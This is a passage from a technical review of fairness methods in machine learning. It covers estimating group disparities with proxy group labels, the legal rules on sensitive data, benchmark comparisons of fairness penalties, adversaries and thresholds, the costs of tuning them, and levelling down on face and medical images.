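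A group classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it estimates group disparities. Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues trained seven gender classifiers on the Adult dataset, with accuracies between 82.7% and 84.5%, and used each to estimate the gap in true positive rate between men and women for the same income classifier. The true gap was 11.5 points, and the estimates ranged from 10.3 to 20.5. The least accurate classifier estimated 12.0, one of the closest values, while the worst estimate, 20.5, came from a classifier whose accuracy was over a point higher.

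Developers can correct such errors with a small set of people whose groups are known, and they need fewer people if they choose them well. On the Adult dataset, labeling the people whose groups the classifier was least certain about gave an accurate estimate with far fewer labels than random selection.

### What the error rate guarantees

Leteno and colleagues prove a bound that makes no assumption about which people the group classifier gets wrong:

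true dependence ≤ measured dependence + c × P(predicted group ≠ true group)

Dependence here is the Wasserstein measure introduced with their method, applied to the task classifier's decisions and the group. The constant c is between 2 and 4, depending on how one measures distance. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups of equal size, both true and predicted, the bound becomes

true demographic parity gap ≤ measured gap + 4 × error rate

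A group classifier that is 99% accurate can hide at most 4 points of the gap. At 88.5%, the classifier's accuracy on the Moji tweets, the limit is 46 points, and at 75% it is 100 points, so the bound rules out nothing. In the lending example, a classifier with a 10% error rate hid 20 points, half of what the bound allows. The guarantee is useful only for very accurate group classifiers, though a less accurate one may still work well if its errors hide little of the gap.

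A group classifier trained on other data may have a different error rate on the task data, and nobody can measure that rate without group labels there. For this case, Leteno and colleagues replace the error rate in the bound with the sum of three terms:

- the group classifier's error rate on the data it was trained on
- the largest difference between the two datasets in how often any two classifiers of the chosen type disagree
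- the combined error, over both datasets, of the best single classifier for the two.

The second term grows as the two datasets' inputs become less alike, and unlabelled data are enough to estimate it. Estimating the third again requires group labels from the task data. The bound also assumes that the same input is equally likely to come from a given group in both datasets. This would fail for surnames, for example, if the same name were common in one ethnic group in one country and in a different group in another country.

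### Group classifiers trained on other data

Leteno and colleagues tested such transfers on Bias in Bios. Their usual group classifier was trained on 1% of the biographies. They replaced it with one trained on either 8,640 synthetic sentences written to test sentiment analysis (EEC) or 2,700 machine-generated descriptions of people (Marked Personas). For a harder test, they deleted gendered words from the generated descriptions but left the biographies unchanged.

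They also tried domain adaptation on the stripped descriptions. The group classifier is trained to predict gender from the descriptions while making the distribution of its last hidden features similar for descriptions and biographies. This requires the text of the biographies but not their gender labels. A weight, η, sets how much the similarity counts.

| Training data for the group classifier | Group accuracy on biographies | Task accuracy | Fairness score |
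|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain training) | – | 82.3 | 85.1 |
| 1% of the biographies | 99.0 | 82.4 | 89.0 |
| EEC | 98.1 | 82.2 | 88.9 |
| Marked Personas | 98.4 | 82.4 | 88.9 |
| Stripped descriptions, no adaptation | 75.3 | 82.5 | 86.8 |
| Stripped descriptions, η = 0.5 | 96.5 | 82.5 | 87.4 |
| Stripped descriptions, η = 1 | 98.0 | 82.4 | 88.7 |
| Stripped descriptions, η = 2 | 95.9 | 82.5 | 87.2 |

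Both synthetic datasets worked almost as well as the biographies themselves. On the stripped descriptions, domain adaptation with η = 1 raised group accuracy from 75.3% to 98.0% and the fairness score from 86.8 to 88.7, close to the usual method's 89.0.

Leteno and colleagues conclude that an accurate group classifier is important, but in their intermediate results, fairness did not improve in proportion to group accuracy. Raising group accuracy from 75.3% to 96.5% improved fairness by only 0.6 points, while the next 1.5 points of accuracy improved it by 1.3. This may be partly because the penalty uses the group classifier's hidden features, which adaptation also changes, rather than its predicted labels. The 75.3% figure is also an average over five runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13.9 points.

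Gender is an easy attribute to transfer because the biographies contain pronouns. Leteno and colleagues had no second dataset to repeat the test for the dialect groups in Moji, so it remains unclear how well the approach works for attributes that leave subtler traces. They also recorded each adapted classifier at the point in training where it did best on the biographies, and finding that point requires gender labels.

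### The dispute over proxy labels

The optimistic view goes back to Gupta, Cotter and colleagues' *Proxy Fairness* (2018). They adjusted the scores of trained classifiers so that each proxy group's share of positive predictions matched its share of positive labels, then measured the mismatch for the true groups. In a system that recommends local businesses, they used the number of customer photographs as a proxy for business size. The average mismatch fell from 9.3 to 6.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy, but using the true sizes reduced it to 0.3.

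On the Adult dataset, adjusting for sex, an apparently unrelated proxy for race, lowered the average mismatch across five racial groups from 3.7 to 2.2 points, about as much as adjusting for race did. However, this proxy barely improved equal opportunity. Gupta and colleagues warn that a badly chosen proxy can reduce both accuracy and fairness.

*Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) studies the threshold adjustment of Hardt and colleagues when group labels are imperfect in training but correct when the lender makes decisions. The adjustment cannot widen the gap in true positive rates or the gap in false positive rates if two conditions hold among people with each true outcome. First, errors in the group labels must be unrelated to the original decisions within each group. Even a moderate violation of this condition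 can widen a gap. Second, the two groups' misclassification rates must add up to no more than 100%, with neither group entirely misclassified. This condition is easy to meet, since random guessing satisfies it.

Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, compared recorded group labels with predicted ones. They trained logistic regressions under a fairness constraint, using a group classifier that was 85% accurate on Adult and 72% accurate on the COMPAS reoffending data. A further version applied the constraint only to people whose group the classifier predicted confidently, and another weighted everyone by that confidence. The gaps are in percentage points.

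| Group labels in the constraint | Adult accuracy | Adult demographic parity gap | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS demographic parity gap | COMPAS true positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 85.1% | 17.1 | 68.1% | 28.5 | 32.5 |
| Recorded | 82.9% | 0.5 | 63.4% | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Predicted | 82.9% | 0.9 | 63.4% | 4.9 | 9.9 |
| Confident predictions only | 83.0% | 0.7 | 67.6% | 8.5 | 6.7 |
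| Weighted by confidence | 84.6% | 3.2 | 67.2% | 2.7 | 6.9 |

The constraint removed most of the demographic parity gap on COMPAS even with 28% of the group labels wrong. Using proxies harmed equal opportunity more than demographic parity, as in the experiments of Gupta and colleagues. On COMPAS, weighting by confidence led to a smaller demographic parity gap than using the recorded labels, with accuracy almost 4 points higher.

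Kenfack and colleagues explain this by arguing that a model can hardly discriminate against people whose group is difficult to infer, so constraining their scores reduces accuracy for little benefit. Their own data support this argument only partly, since COMPAS had the largest gaps of their five datasets despite a fairly inaccurate group classifier. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) supports it better. Biased labels did the most damage in datasets such as Adult, where a classifier can predict the group from the other inputs with an AUC above 0.9. In COMPAS, where the AUC was below 0.7, even the most heavily biased labels did not significantly change the fairness measure.

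If only confident predictions are kept, the people who remain may not be typical of their group. *Fairness Under Unawareness* examined about 17 million US mortgage applications, with race predicted from the neighbourhood. Yes-or-no labels overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, more so as the required confidence rose. At a required confidence of 90%, 63% of applicants received no label. Applicants living where their own group predominates are the easiest to label, and for Black and Hispanic applicants those neighbourhoods had lower approval rates. Soft memberships understated the gaps.

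*Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) proves that the possible error in an uncorrected measurement grows with both the proxy's error rate and the true disparity. It advises trusting such measurements only when the proxy is accurate and the disparity is small. A developer cannot check the second condition without already knowing roughly how large the disparity is, which is what the measurement is meant to estimate.

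Some recent methods need no group labels even for training the group classifier. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, fit a statistical model that clusters people by inputs thought to depend on the sensitive attribute. They penalise dependence between predictions and cluster membership, and report much smaller disparities on Adult, COMPAS and a medical dataset, with a modest loss of accuracy. However, the clusters may reflect some other division, such as income, and checking whether they match the intended groups requires recorded labels.

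In *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing*, Ni, Han and colleagues (2024) reject proxies because they are hard to choose for images and audio and can be misleading when labels are biased. They noticed that disparities grow with the task classifier's confidence. On COMPAS, the largest gap in error rates between racial groups was 13 points among predictions with less than 60% confidence, and gaps reached 35 to 37 points when confidence was above 80%. In their method, therefore, a classifier that starts from the uncertain cases guides one that starts from the confident cases.

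### Rules on collecting and inferring group data

US lending law explains much of the demand for proxies. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans racial discrimination, but its regulations generally bar lenders from collecting an applicant's race except for mortgages, where another law requires it. Lenders may also ask applicants to volunteer their race for compliance checks.

When race data is missing, regulators have inferred race from surname and address, an approach that supported a $98 million fine against a large car lender. Critics objected that the method overstated disparities. Insurance regulators are now considering inferred race too. Xin and colleagues describe a draft testing framework in Colorado and a circular letter in New York that both contemplate its use when insurers have no direct records. These rules concern testing for discrimination and do not settle whether a developer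 may train on inferred race, which raises the question of disparate treatment discussed earlier.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal race, ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Sex and age are not listed, so only the regulation's ordinary rules cover them. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the stricter protection extends to data that reveal the listed characteristics indirectly. Training a group classifier on synthetic text avoids collecting recorded labels, but using it to infer real people's ethnicity may still require an exception.

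Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties and delete them after correcting the bias. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The amended Act has been in force since July 2026, and the current scope of the permission depends on its final wording, which may differ from the proposal.

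Using a group classifier can put people at risk even when the law permits it. Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues point out that assigning someone the wrong gender can harm them, and that an organisation may later repurpose a classifier built for an internal audit.

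## How the methods compare on disparity, accuracy, stability and cost

Developers can't compare scores from separate papers to find which method removes the most disparity for the least loss of accuracy. Han and colleagues found that earlier papers reported accuracies from about 68% to 85% on the Adult dataset. The lowest accuracy is worse than that of predicting a low income for everyone, which is right about 75% of the time.

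### Why scores from separate papers differ

Papers clean and split the data differently, use different networks and put unequal effort into tuning. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) searched for the best settings for each method and dataset, whereas many earlier studies had used the same settings throughout. It found that the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, consistently affected the balance between fairness and accuracy.

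Tuning can also make an ineffective method appear to reduce disparity. Suppose measurements of the gap between groups on a test set have a random error of about 3 points. If a paper reports one run of plain training but the best of 14 penalty weights, chosen on the same test set, it will show an improvement of about 5 points on average even if the penalty does nothing.

The rule for choosing the final model also affects the comparison. In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) trained ordinary medical image classifiers with many settings and compared three ways to pick one. Picking by results for the worst-served group gave that group a significantly better AUC than picking by overall results, with no significant loss of overall AUC. A paper that picked its own model by worst-group results and the plainly trained model by overall results would report a gain unrelated to its method.

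### Reading a trade-off curve

Benchmarks avoid some of these problems by running every method on the same splits and plotting a curve for each. Each value of λ produces a network with one accuracy and one gap, which give one point on the curve. In *Decoupling Bias, Aligning Distributions* (2025), a paper on detecting faked videos, raising λ from 0.003 to 0.005 made the detector fairer but lowered its AUC, a typical trade-off along such a curve.

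One network is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on both disparity and accuracy and better on one of them. Otherwise, the choice depends on how much accuracy the developer will give up to reduce disparity. Comparisons should therefore hold either disparity or accuracy fixed across methods. A table with one row per method shows results for only one λ per method, and a different λ could change the ranking.

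A curve can be judged against a simple baseline that uses no fairness method. On Adult, plain training in the experiments of Liu and colleagues had an accuracy of 85.6% and a demographic parity gap of 16.5 points. Replacing a random 92% of the predictions with "low income" would reduce the gap to 1.3 points and accuracy to 76%. A penalty has to do clearly better than this to justify its use.

Accuracy also shows when a network with a low disparity has collapsed. When Liu and colleagues used a very narrow kernel in their Cauchy-Schwarz penalty, the equal opportunity gap fell to 0.75 points, but accuracy was 24.8%, about what a network would get by predicting a high income for everyone.

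### The Fair Fairness Benchmark

The Fair Fairness Benchmark (FFB; Han et al., 2023) is still the largest comparison of penalties and adversaries. It covers 14 datasets, counting different tasks on the same data separately. Its 45,079 training runs took 14,428 GPU-hours, or about 19 GPU-minutes each.

Han and colleagues first trained plain classifiers ten times, with different data splits and random starting points, to check whether the datasets had a disparity to remove. They advise against using six of the datasets. In the employment task from the US census, the parity gap between the sexes was only 0.6 points. In the German credit data, which has 1,000 records, the gap averaged 7.4 points with a standard deviation of 4.4, so a method might seem to halve it only because of how the data were split.

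The HSIC penalty gave the best trade-off overall. Its lead was clearest on tabular data, and it did relatively worse on photographs. For most of the direct penalties, increasing λ reliably reduced the gap.

The results for an adversary that reads the task classifier's output, by contrast, were scattered across the plot, and changing λ did not move them predictably. But the method of Madras and colleagues, whose adversary reads the representation, had the most stable fairness measures of all during training. The benchmark is therefore evidence against output adversaries, a common design, but not against adversaries in general. Both versions used gradient reversal, without the projection that Zhang and colleagues added to their output adversary.

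The fairness measures generally varied more during training than accuracy did, so the reported gap depends on when training stops. Han and colleagues got stable results by reducing the learning rate in stages and stopping once it was very low. Across image networks with 11.6 million to 126.9 million weights, size had no clear relationship with accuracy or disparity.

Text was an exception to several of these patterns. When the network classified online comments as toxic or not, accuracy was the unstable measure. Changing λ had no visible effect on the parity gap, but it did affect the ratio between the groups' shares of positive predictions, so a developer who tuned λ by the gap alone would have missed that effect.

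### When one group is rare or tied to the label

In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2021) varied the data to find where methods fail, whereas FFB used datasets as they were. They trained about 3,000 models, some on Adult with age as the sensitive attribute and some on images of handwritten digits. The digit task was to tell even numbers from odd ones, and the background colour, red or blue, defined the group. The test data always had equal numbers of every combination of group and label.

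Disparities grew as blue digits fell from half of the training images to 10%, 1% and 0.1%. They grew more when colour and label were linked, as when 10% of the even digits but 90% of the odd ones were blue. This happened with plain training and with all seven fairness methods, most of which used an adversary or matched the groups' representations.

At 0.1%, the blue group had only 25 images, so its results could suffer because it was outnumbered or because it had too few images to learn from. To separate these causes, Reddy and colleagues kept the share at 0.1% and enlarged the dataset up to a thousandfold. The plain network hardly improved. A version of Madras and colleagues' method did improve, but it still performed worse than with balanced data. An adversary can therefore help a network learn from extra data on a rare group, but it can't substitute for having that data.

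The study also found that the random starting point changed the results of almost every method. The versions of Madras and colleagues' method were the most stable, as in FFB. The study's scores are optimistic because, for each measure, Reddy and colleagues report the setting that did best on the test data. A method's accuracy and its parity gap may therefore come from different networks.

### Eight methods on the Adult dataset

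In December 2025, Liu and colleagues published a comparison of most of the methods on one task, predicting high income on the Adult dataset with sex as the sensitive attribute. The table shows averages over ten splits, with standard deviations after the ± signs. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 85.63% | 16.5 ± 0.9 | 8.4 ± 3.2 |
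| Mean gap | 82.42% | 1.29 ± 0.95 | 20.15 ± 1.13 |
| Mutual information | 81.81% | 0.7 ± 0.4 | 12.5 ± 2.4 |
| MMD | 81.90% | 2.5 ± 0.5 | 17.5 |
| HSIC | 82.89% | 2.7 ± 0.5 | 18.5 ± 1.2 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.31% | 2.4 ± 0.9 | 2.3 ± 1.0 |
| Adversary | 81.58% | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |
| Group thresholds | 80.25% | 5.8 ± 1.7 | 2.1 ± 1.4 |

Adding the adversary lowered accuracy by 4 points and left the average parity gap unchanged. The gap's standard deviation across runs was 7.5 points, so some runs must have narrowed it considerably while others widened it. Tuning may partly explain these poor results. Liu and colleagues tried 10 penalty weights for the adversary, all between 0.5 and 3.5, but 15 for their own penalty, from 0.000001 to 150. Zhang and colleagues got much better results with an adversary on the same dataset, using a simpler classifier and a carefully chosen schedule for λ.

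On Adult, the mean-gap penalty almost eliminated the parity gap but more than doubled the equal opportunity gap. The two criteria conflict when base rates differ between groups, as they do strongly on Adult. The conflict was milder on the COMPAS reoffending data, where every penalty narrowed both gaps.

The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty appears to avoid the conflict because equal opportunity ignores false positives. On Adult, a useful classifier can have small gaps in both columns only if it wrongly marks low-earning women as high earners more often than low-earning men. If women's true positive rate is 50 points above their false positive rate, their false positive rate must exceed men's by at least about 10 points.

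Other figures in the same paper also weaken the case for this penalty. With this penalty, the average scores of high-earning men and women differed by 15 points, compared with 11 points under the mean-gap penalty, so the advantage on equal opportunity depends on the decision threshold. None of the seven kernel widths tested separately on the same task reproduced the main result. Widths from 5 to 20 left parity gaps of 16 to 22 points, no better than plain training. Independent experiments would have to confirm the ranking before a developer relied on it.

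In the table, group thresholds (the method of Hardt and colleagues) have lower accuracy than any penalty. This is one of the unfair comparisons that Cruz and Hardt describe, because the threshold method is designed to reach exact equality, while the penalties may leave a gap.

The loss of accuracy depended more on the task than on the choice of penalty. The five penalties reduced accuracy by 2.3 to 3.8 points on Adult with sex as the attribute, and by 0.2 to 3.5 points when predicting long commutes from census data. On CelebA photographs labelled "attractive" or not, they reduced accuracy by 12.6 to 15.7 points while cutting the gap between men and women from 51.7 points to between 0.5 and 4.0. Liu and colleagues describe the losses from their penalty as small, which is true only of the tabular data.

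Thresholds may work better than penalties on those photographs. The randomised thresholds of Alabdulmohsin and Lucic reduced the same gap to 2 points or less with an accuracy of 71–73%, compared with 62–66% for the penalties. The two papers used different networks and image sizes, but both started from an accuracy of nearly 80%.

### Benchmarks that find no benefit

Two other comparisons found almost no improvement over plain training. One of them, MEDFAIR, tested plain training and ten alternatives, including balanced sampling, separate last layers and adversaries, on ten medical imaging datasets. It used more than 7,000 models and 6,800 GPU-hours. No method significantly beat plain training on overall AUC, the lowest group AUC or the difference in AUC between groups.

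SWAD ranked first on overall and worst-group AUC, though it was not designed for fairness and uses no group labels. It averages the network's weights from many points in training, which tends to make predictions more robust. Even SWAD's lead over plain training was not statistically significant.

MEDFAIR's test could easily miss a modest improvement. It ranks the 11 methods on each of about 20 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, then compares their average ranks. With this many methods and combinations, two methods count as different only if their average ranks are more than three places apart. Half of the datasets have fewer than 600 images or scans, which also makes individual results noisy.

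Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used more data in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*. They studied knowledge tracing, in which a network predicts whether a student will answer the next question correctly, so that teaching software can choose what the student should practise. One dataset held 15.9 million answers from 118,971 school pupils, and the other held 166,875 assessments from 19,822 university students. They trained four types of network in three ways: with standard training, with the reweighting formula of Kamiran and Calders, and with an adversary on the internal features.

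The disparity measure is ABROCA, the area between the two groups' ROC curves. A ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. Under plain training, ABROCA was 0.018 to 0.023 between pupils who qualified for free school meals and those who did not, and 0.015 to 0.019 between male and female university students.

Reweighting and adversarial training changed ABROCA by at most 0.0015, with one exception. For one type of network on the university data, an adversary at λ = 1 reduced ABROCA from 0.019 to 0.004, but AUC also fell from 0.839 to 0.711. At λ = 0.1 and 0.3, both metrics stayed almost the same for that network. Dang and colleagues call this a cliff instead of a trade-off, but they tried no value between 0.3 and 1, where a usable setting might lie.

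The adversary was able to learn to identify the group, and did so in two of the four networks at λ = 0.1, but at λ = 1 it was at chance in all four. Dang and colleagues conclude that the features held little information about group and that the disparity had another source, such as less reliable labels for some groups. However, they did not train new probes afterwards, so the features may still have held information that the adversary missed.

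The choice of network mattered more than either remedy. The most accurate network on the school data also had the largest ABROCA between the two income groups. When Dang and colleagues removed the part that estimates each question's difficulty, AUC fell from 0.807 to 0.766 and ABROCA fell from 0.023 to 0.018.

These findings do not contradict FFB, because the benchmarks measure different things. FFB mainly compares decisions and scores between groups, while AUC and ABROCA measure how well a network ranks people within each group, for example by scoring sick patients above healthy ones. A demographic parity penalty can give two groups the same share of positive decisions by raising or lowering scores, but this need not improve the ranking within the group that the network ranks less accurately. A hospital whose network ranks one group's X-rays poorly therefore has little reason to expect the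 penalty to help.

### Constraints compared with penalties

With hard constraints, the developer would not have to search for λ, and Khatti and colleagues had found them promising on small networks. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) compared four constrained methods with plain training and with a penalty method. The task was to predict which of 17,917 people in Oklahoma had high incomes, and the constraint limited the difference in average loss between white and non-white people.

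On test data, the penalty had little effect: accuracy fell from 79.1% to 78.9%, and the benchmark's score for violations of equalized odds fell from 0.155 to 0.141. The most balanced constrained method lowered the score to 0.108, but its accuracy was 77.7%. Neither method did better on both measures, so the experiment does not show that constraints give a better trade-off.

In a second experiment, with five groups defined by marital status, the penalty and the constrained methods performed about equally well. Finding a good λ for the penalty took extra runs beforehand, and the results were sensitive to it. The constrained methods were less sensitive, but they have their own settings, with at least five for the most balanced method. All these networks were small enough to train on a laptop. Kliachkin and colleagues point out that no existing algorithm comes with a guarantee for constrained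 deep networks.

### What each method adds to training

The table compares the costs. Every method also needs group labels on some held-out data, to check whether it has worked.

| Method | Extra networks | Extra work per training step | Group labels needed | Extra settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | None | None | Training data | None |
| Mean gap, mutual information | None | Averages over the batch | Training data | λ |
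| MMD, HSIC, Cauchy-Schwarz | None | Comparing every pair in the batch | Training data | λ, kernel width |
| Adversary | One | Usually one to five adversary updates | Training data | λ, adversary's size, learning rate and number of updates |
| Frozen group classifier with critic | Two | One to four critic updates | A small separate set | λ, critic's settings |
| Hard constraint | None | Estimating the constraint and its gradient | Training data | Permitted gap, several step sizes |
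| Group thresholds | None | None | Held-out data and every new decision | Permitted gap |

Comparing every pair rarely adds much computation. Liu and colleagues used batches of 1,024 people on Adult, which makes about a million pairs. At 20 arithmetic operations per pair, the penalty takes about 21 million operations per training step. Their network has about 200,000 weights, and a training step takes roughly six operations per weight for each person, or 1.2 billion. The penalty adds about 2% to this. That percentage grows in proportion to the batch size, so it would reach about 14% with batches eight times as large.

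An adversary is usually small, and with gradient reversal it trains in the same pass as the rest of the model, so it adds little computation. Updating it several times per step on fresh batches adds more, because the encoder must first process each batch. Processing a batch takes about a third of the computation of a full training step, so with five such updates, each step would take about 2.7 times as much computation.

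Group labels can be harder to obtain than computing power. In the school data of Dang and colleagues, 71% of pupils had no record of whether they qualified for free meals. Buying more computing power can't recover that information, but predicted group labels can stand in for it, subject to the errors described in the previous section.

### Why tuning costs more than the penalty

Searching for a good λ takes far more compute than the penalty adds to each training step. Han and colleagues tried 14 values of λ for the mean-gap penalty and 15 for HSIC. Running 14 values with ten random starting points each takes 140 runs, or about 45 GPU-hours at the benchmark's average of 0.32 per run, compared with 3.2 for ten runs of plain training. If the penalty slows each run by 2%, it accounts for less than one of the 45 hours. Trying five kernel widths with each λ would bring the total to 224 hours.

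A developer can reduce the number of runs from 140 to 24 by searching with one starting point and repeating only the best setting. This works if results are stable, as they mostly are for direct penalties, but it can give misleading results with an adversary. In the Adult comparison, the parity gap had a standard deviation of 7.5 points with the adversary and 0.95 with the mean-gap penalty. Measuring the adversary's average gap as precisely as the penalty's would therefore take about 62 times as many runs.

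The search also requires group labels. If the true positive rate is about 80% in both groups, measuring the gap to within 2 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, takes about 3,200 truly positive people from each group in the held-out data. By comparison, Leteno and colleagues trained their group classifier on only about 2,570 biographies. A frozen group classifier can make training possible with a small number of group labels, but tuning the penalty precisely may require more.

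Thresholds avoid most of this computation because the same trained network can be used for every permitted gap. Reweighting doesn't require a search over λ either. Both methods, and the selection rule from MEDFAIR, need little enough computation to try before any penalty. The selection rule needs no training beyond the runs a developer would do anyway.

### Freezing the encoder or training an adapter

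If the developer still needs a penalty, freezing the encoder reduces the computation in each run. The encoder processes every example once, and the developer stores the resulting vectors and trains only a small network on them for each λ. Leteno and colleagues used fixed BERT vectors this way, and Han and colleagues did the same for the toxic comments. The 768-number vectors for the 257,000 training biographies in Bias in Bios take up about 0.8 gigabytes.

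Freezing the encoder saves more compute as the number of runs grows. A full training step takes about three times as much compute as a forward pass on the same examples, so three epochs of full training take about as much as nine forward passes through the data. With 14 values of λ and three starting points, there are 42 runs, which take as much compute as 42 × 9 = 378 forward passes. With a frozen encoder, the same runs need one forward pass through the data, plus the training of 42 small networks, which takes little compute by comparison.

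Freezing lets the penalty change only the small network. The stored vectors keep all their information about group, and if they describe one group poorly, the network cannot recover the missing information. The network can still learn to rely less on group information, as the method of Leteno and colleagues did on biographies.

Adapters are a compromise that lets the developer alter the encoder's behaviour while training very few weights, about 1% of those in each adapted matrix in the experiments of Kamalaruban and colleagues. This mainly saves memory, because the widely used Adam optimiser stores two extra numbers for every weight it trains. It also makes it practical to keep a separate adapter for each λ. Computation falls much less, because every step still runs forwards and backwards through the whole network, and skipping the gradients of the frozen weights saves at most about a third.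 A long search over λ takes far less computation with stored vectors, but an adapter is worth the extra computation if the encoder's features need to change.

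## Which groups lose accuracy, and do the gains hold on new data?

A method can close the gap between groups while barely changing average accuracy and still leave people worse off. Suppose a network screens two groups of 1,000 people for a disease that 50 people in each group have. Under plain training, it finds more of the sick people in group A than in group B.

| | Sick people found in A, of 50 | Sick people found in B, of 50 | False alarms | True positive rate gap | Accuracy |
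|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 45 | 35 | 100 | 20 points | 94.0% |
| Method 1 | 45 | 45 | 112 | 0 points | 93.9% |
| Method 2 | 35 | 35 | 92 | 0 points | 93.9% |

Method 1 finds ten more sick people than plain training, while method 2 misses ten more. Accuracy barely changes because few people are sick and the change in false alarms offsets most of the difference. Method 2 levels down, meaning it closes the gap by making results worse for the better-served group without helping the other. Someone who sees only the accuracy and the gap cannot tell the two methods apart.

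### Levelling down on face photographs

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) checked seven existing fairness methods for this problem. They trained networks on CelebA, with men and women as the groups, and averaged the results over 13 labels such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses". The table shows four of the methods, each below its baseline, a plainly trained network. For each label, "better" means the group with the higher result and "worse" means the group with the lower one.

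| Method | Accuracy, better group | Accuracy, worse group | True positive rate, better group | True positive rate, worse group | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, one network per label | 94.5 | 90.1 | 73.9 | 61.3 | 12.5 |
| Squared mean-gap penalty | 94.4 | 87.9 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 3.8 |
| Plain training, one network for all labels | 93.7 | 89.5 | 72.3 | 57.1 | 15.2 |
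| Adversary | 93.2 | 88.1 | 59.6 | 40.7 | 18.9 |
| Weighting | 93.4 | 89.1 | 67.4 | 59.7 | 7.7 |
| Separate last layers | 93.0 | 88.9 | 75.6 | 66.0 | 9.6 |

The penalty, which compares the average scores of truly positive men and women, cut the true positive rate gap by more than two-thirds. It did so by lowering the rate 18 points in the better-served group and 9 points in the worse-served group. The worse-served group also lost 2.3 points of accuracy while the better-served group lost almost none, so the accuracy gap widened. The adversary lowered both true positive rates and widened the gap. Another method, which blends examples from the two groups, roughly halved the gap but lowered both rates by about 30 points.

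All seven methods lowered accuracy for the worse-served group, but weighting raised that group's true positive rate by 2.7 points, and separate last layers raised it by 9. A hospital that worries mainly about missed cases might accept the small loss of accuracy.

Levelling down also occurs in face recognition. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) trained the extra layers of Morales and colleagues against an adversary that predicts gender. Training the layers to make men's vectors look female reduced the accuracy gap from 4.6 points to 1.8, but accuracy fell from 94.1% to 87.7% for men and from 89.5% to 85.9% for women. Making women's vectors look male widened the gap to 8.4 points.

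### Why the penalty runs out of errors

Zietlow and colleagues explain the CelebA results by dividing each group's expected error into three parts. Noise comes from inconsistent labels, bias is the systematic error that remains whichever sample the network trains on, and variance is the extra error from training on one particular sample. A small model makes many systematic errors, which it also makes on its training data, so a penalty can rebalance them between groups.

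A large image network can fit every training photograph, which brings its systematic error close to zero. Each photograph has only one label, so there is no disagreement between labels to count as noise. The gap between groups on new photographs therefore comes almost entirely from the difference in variance, which does not show up in the training photographs.

For example, people in the training data whose true label is positive might have an average score of 0.999 in one group and 0.997 in the other. The squared gap is 0.000004, so the penalty has almost no effect, even if the network recognises 74% of positive cases in one group and 61% in the other on new photographs.

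The penalty can still narrow the gap on new data by making the network worse, because a classifier that guesses at random has the same true positive rate in both groups. Zietlow and colleagues suspect that penalties make the network worse by adding noise to the gradients, but they did not test this.

This argument does not apply to demographic parity, since even perfect predictions leave a parity gap to penalise when base rates differ.

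### Creating more examples of the worst-served group

If the problem is poor performance on new examples, more varied training data should help. To provide it, Zietlow and colleagues create artificial photographs with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which can turn a vector into a realistic image and an image back into a vector. Their method starts from the vector of a real photograph, finds similar photographs with the same label, and picks a random point between the original vector and those of a few of these neighbours. The GAN then turns that point into a new image with the same label.

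After each training step, the procedure creates more images for the group with the worst results on held-out photographs. When the groups were men and women, this raised accuracy for the group with worse results by only 0.2 points, and the gap in true positive rate between men and women grew from 12.5 to 14.3 points.

The method worked much better with four groups, defined by sex and by whether the label was present. With 160,000 training photographs and 32 labels, it raised the lowest group accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1% and lowered the true positive rate gap from 22.0 points to 12.3. Average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. Creating images without targeting the worst group barely changed these figures, so the benefit came from the targeting.

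Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a network by its error on the worst-served group and, where possible, collecting more real data for that group. Levelling down cannot reduce the worst group's error, though it can narrow the gap between groups.

### Is levelling down ever justified?

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that making a classifier less accurate for one group to match another is rarely justified. (Russell also co-wrote the CelebA study.) If a network misses more cancers among Black patients than among white patients, making it miss more among white patients helps nobody. They call the prevailing approach "strict egalitarianism by default" because developers treat equality as the only thing that matters without having chosen to.

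They trace the problem to the usual goal of finding the most accurate classifier that treats the groups equally. Changing the predictions the classifier is least sure about reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these. The classifier therefore closes the gap partly by raising the rate in one group and partly by lowering it in the other. In the screening example, it might find 40 sick people in each group, although finding 45 in each would also close the gap.

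Equal treatment can also be an insult. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the US Supreme Court allowed this in 1971. Black residents gained no access to a pool, and the city showed contempt for them by closing the pools.

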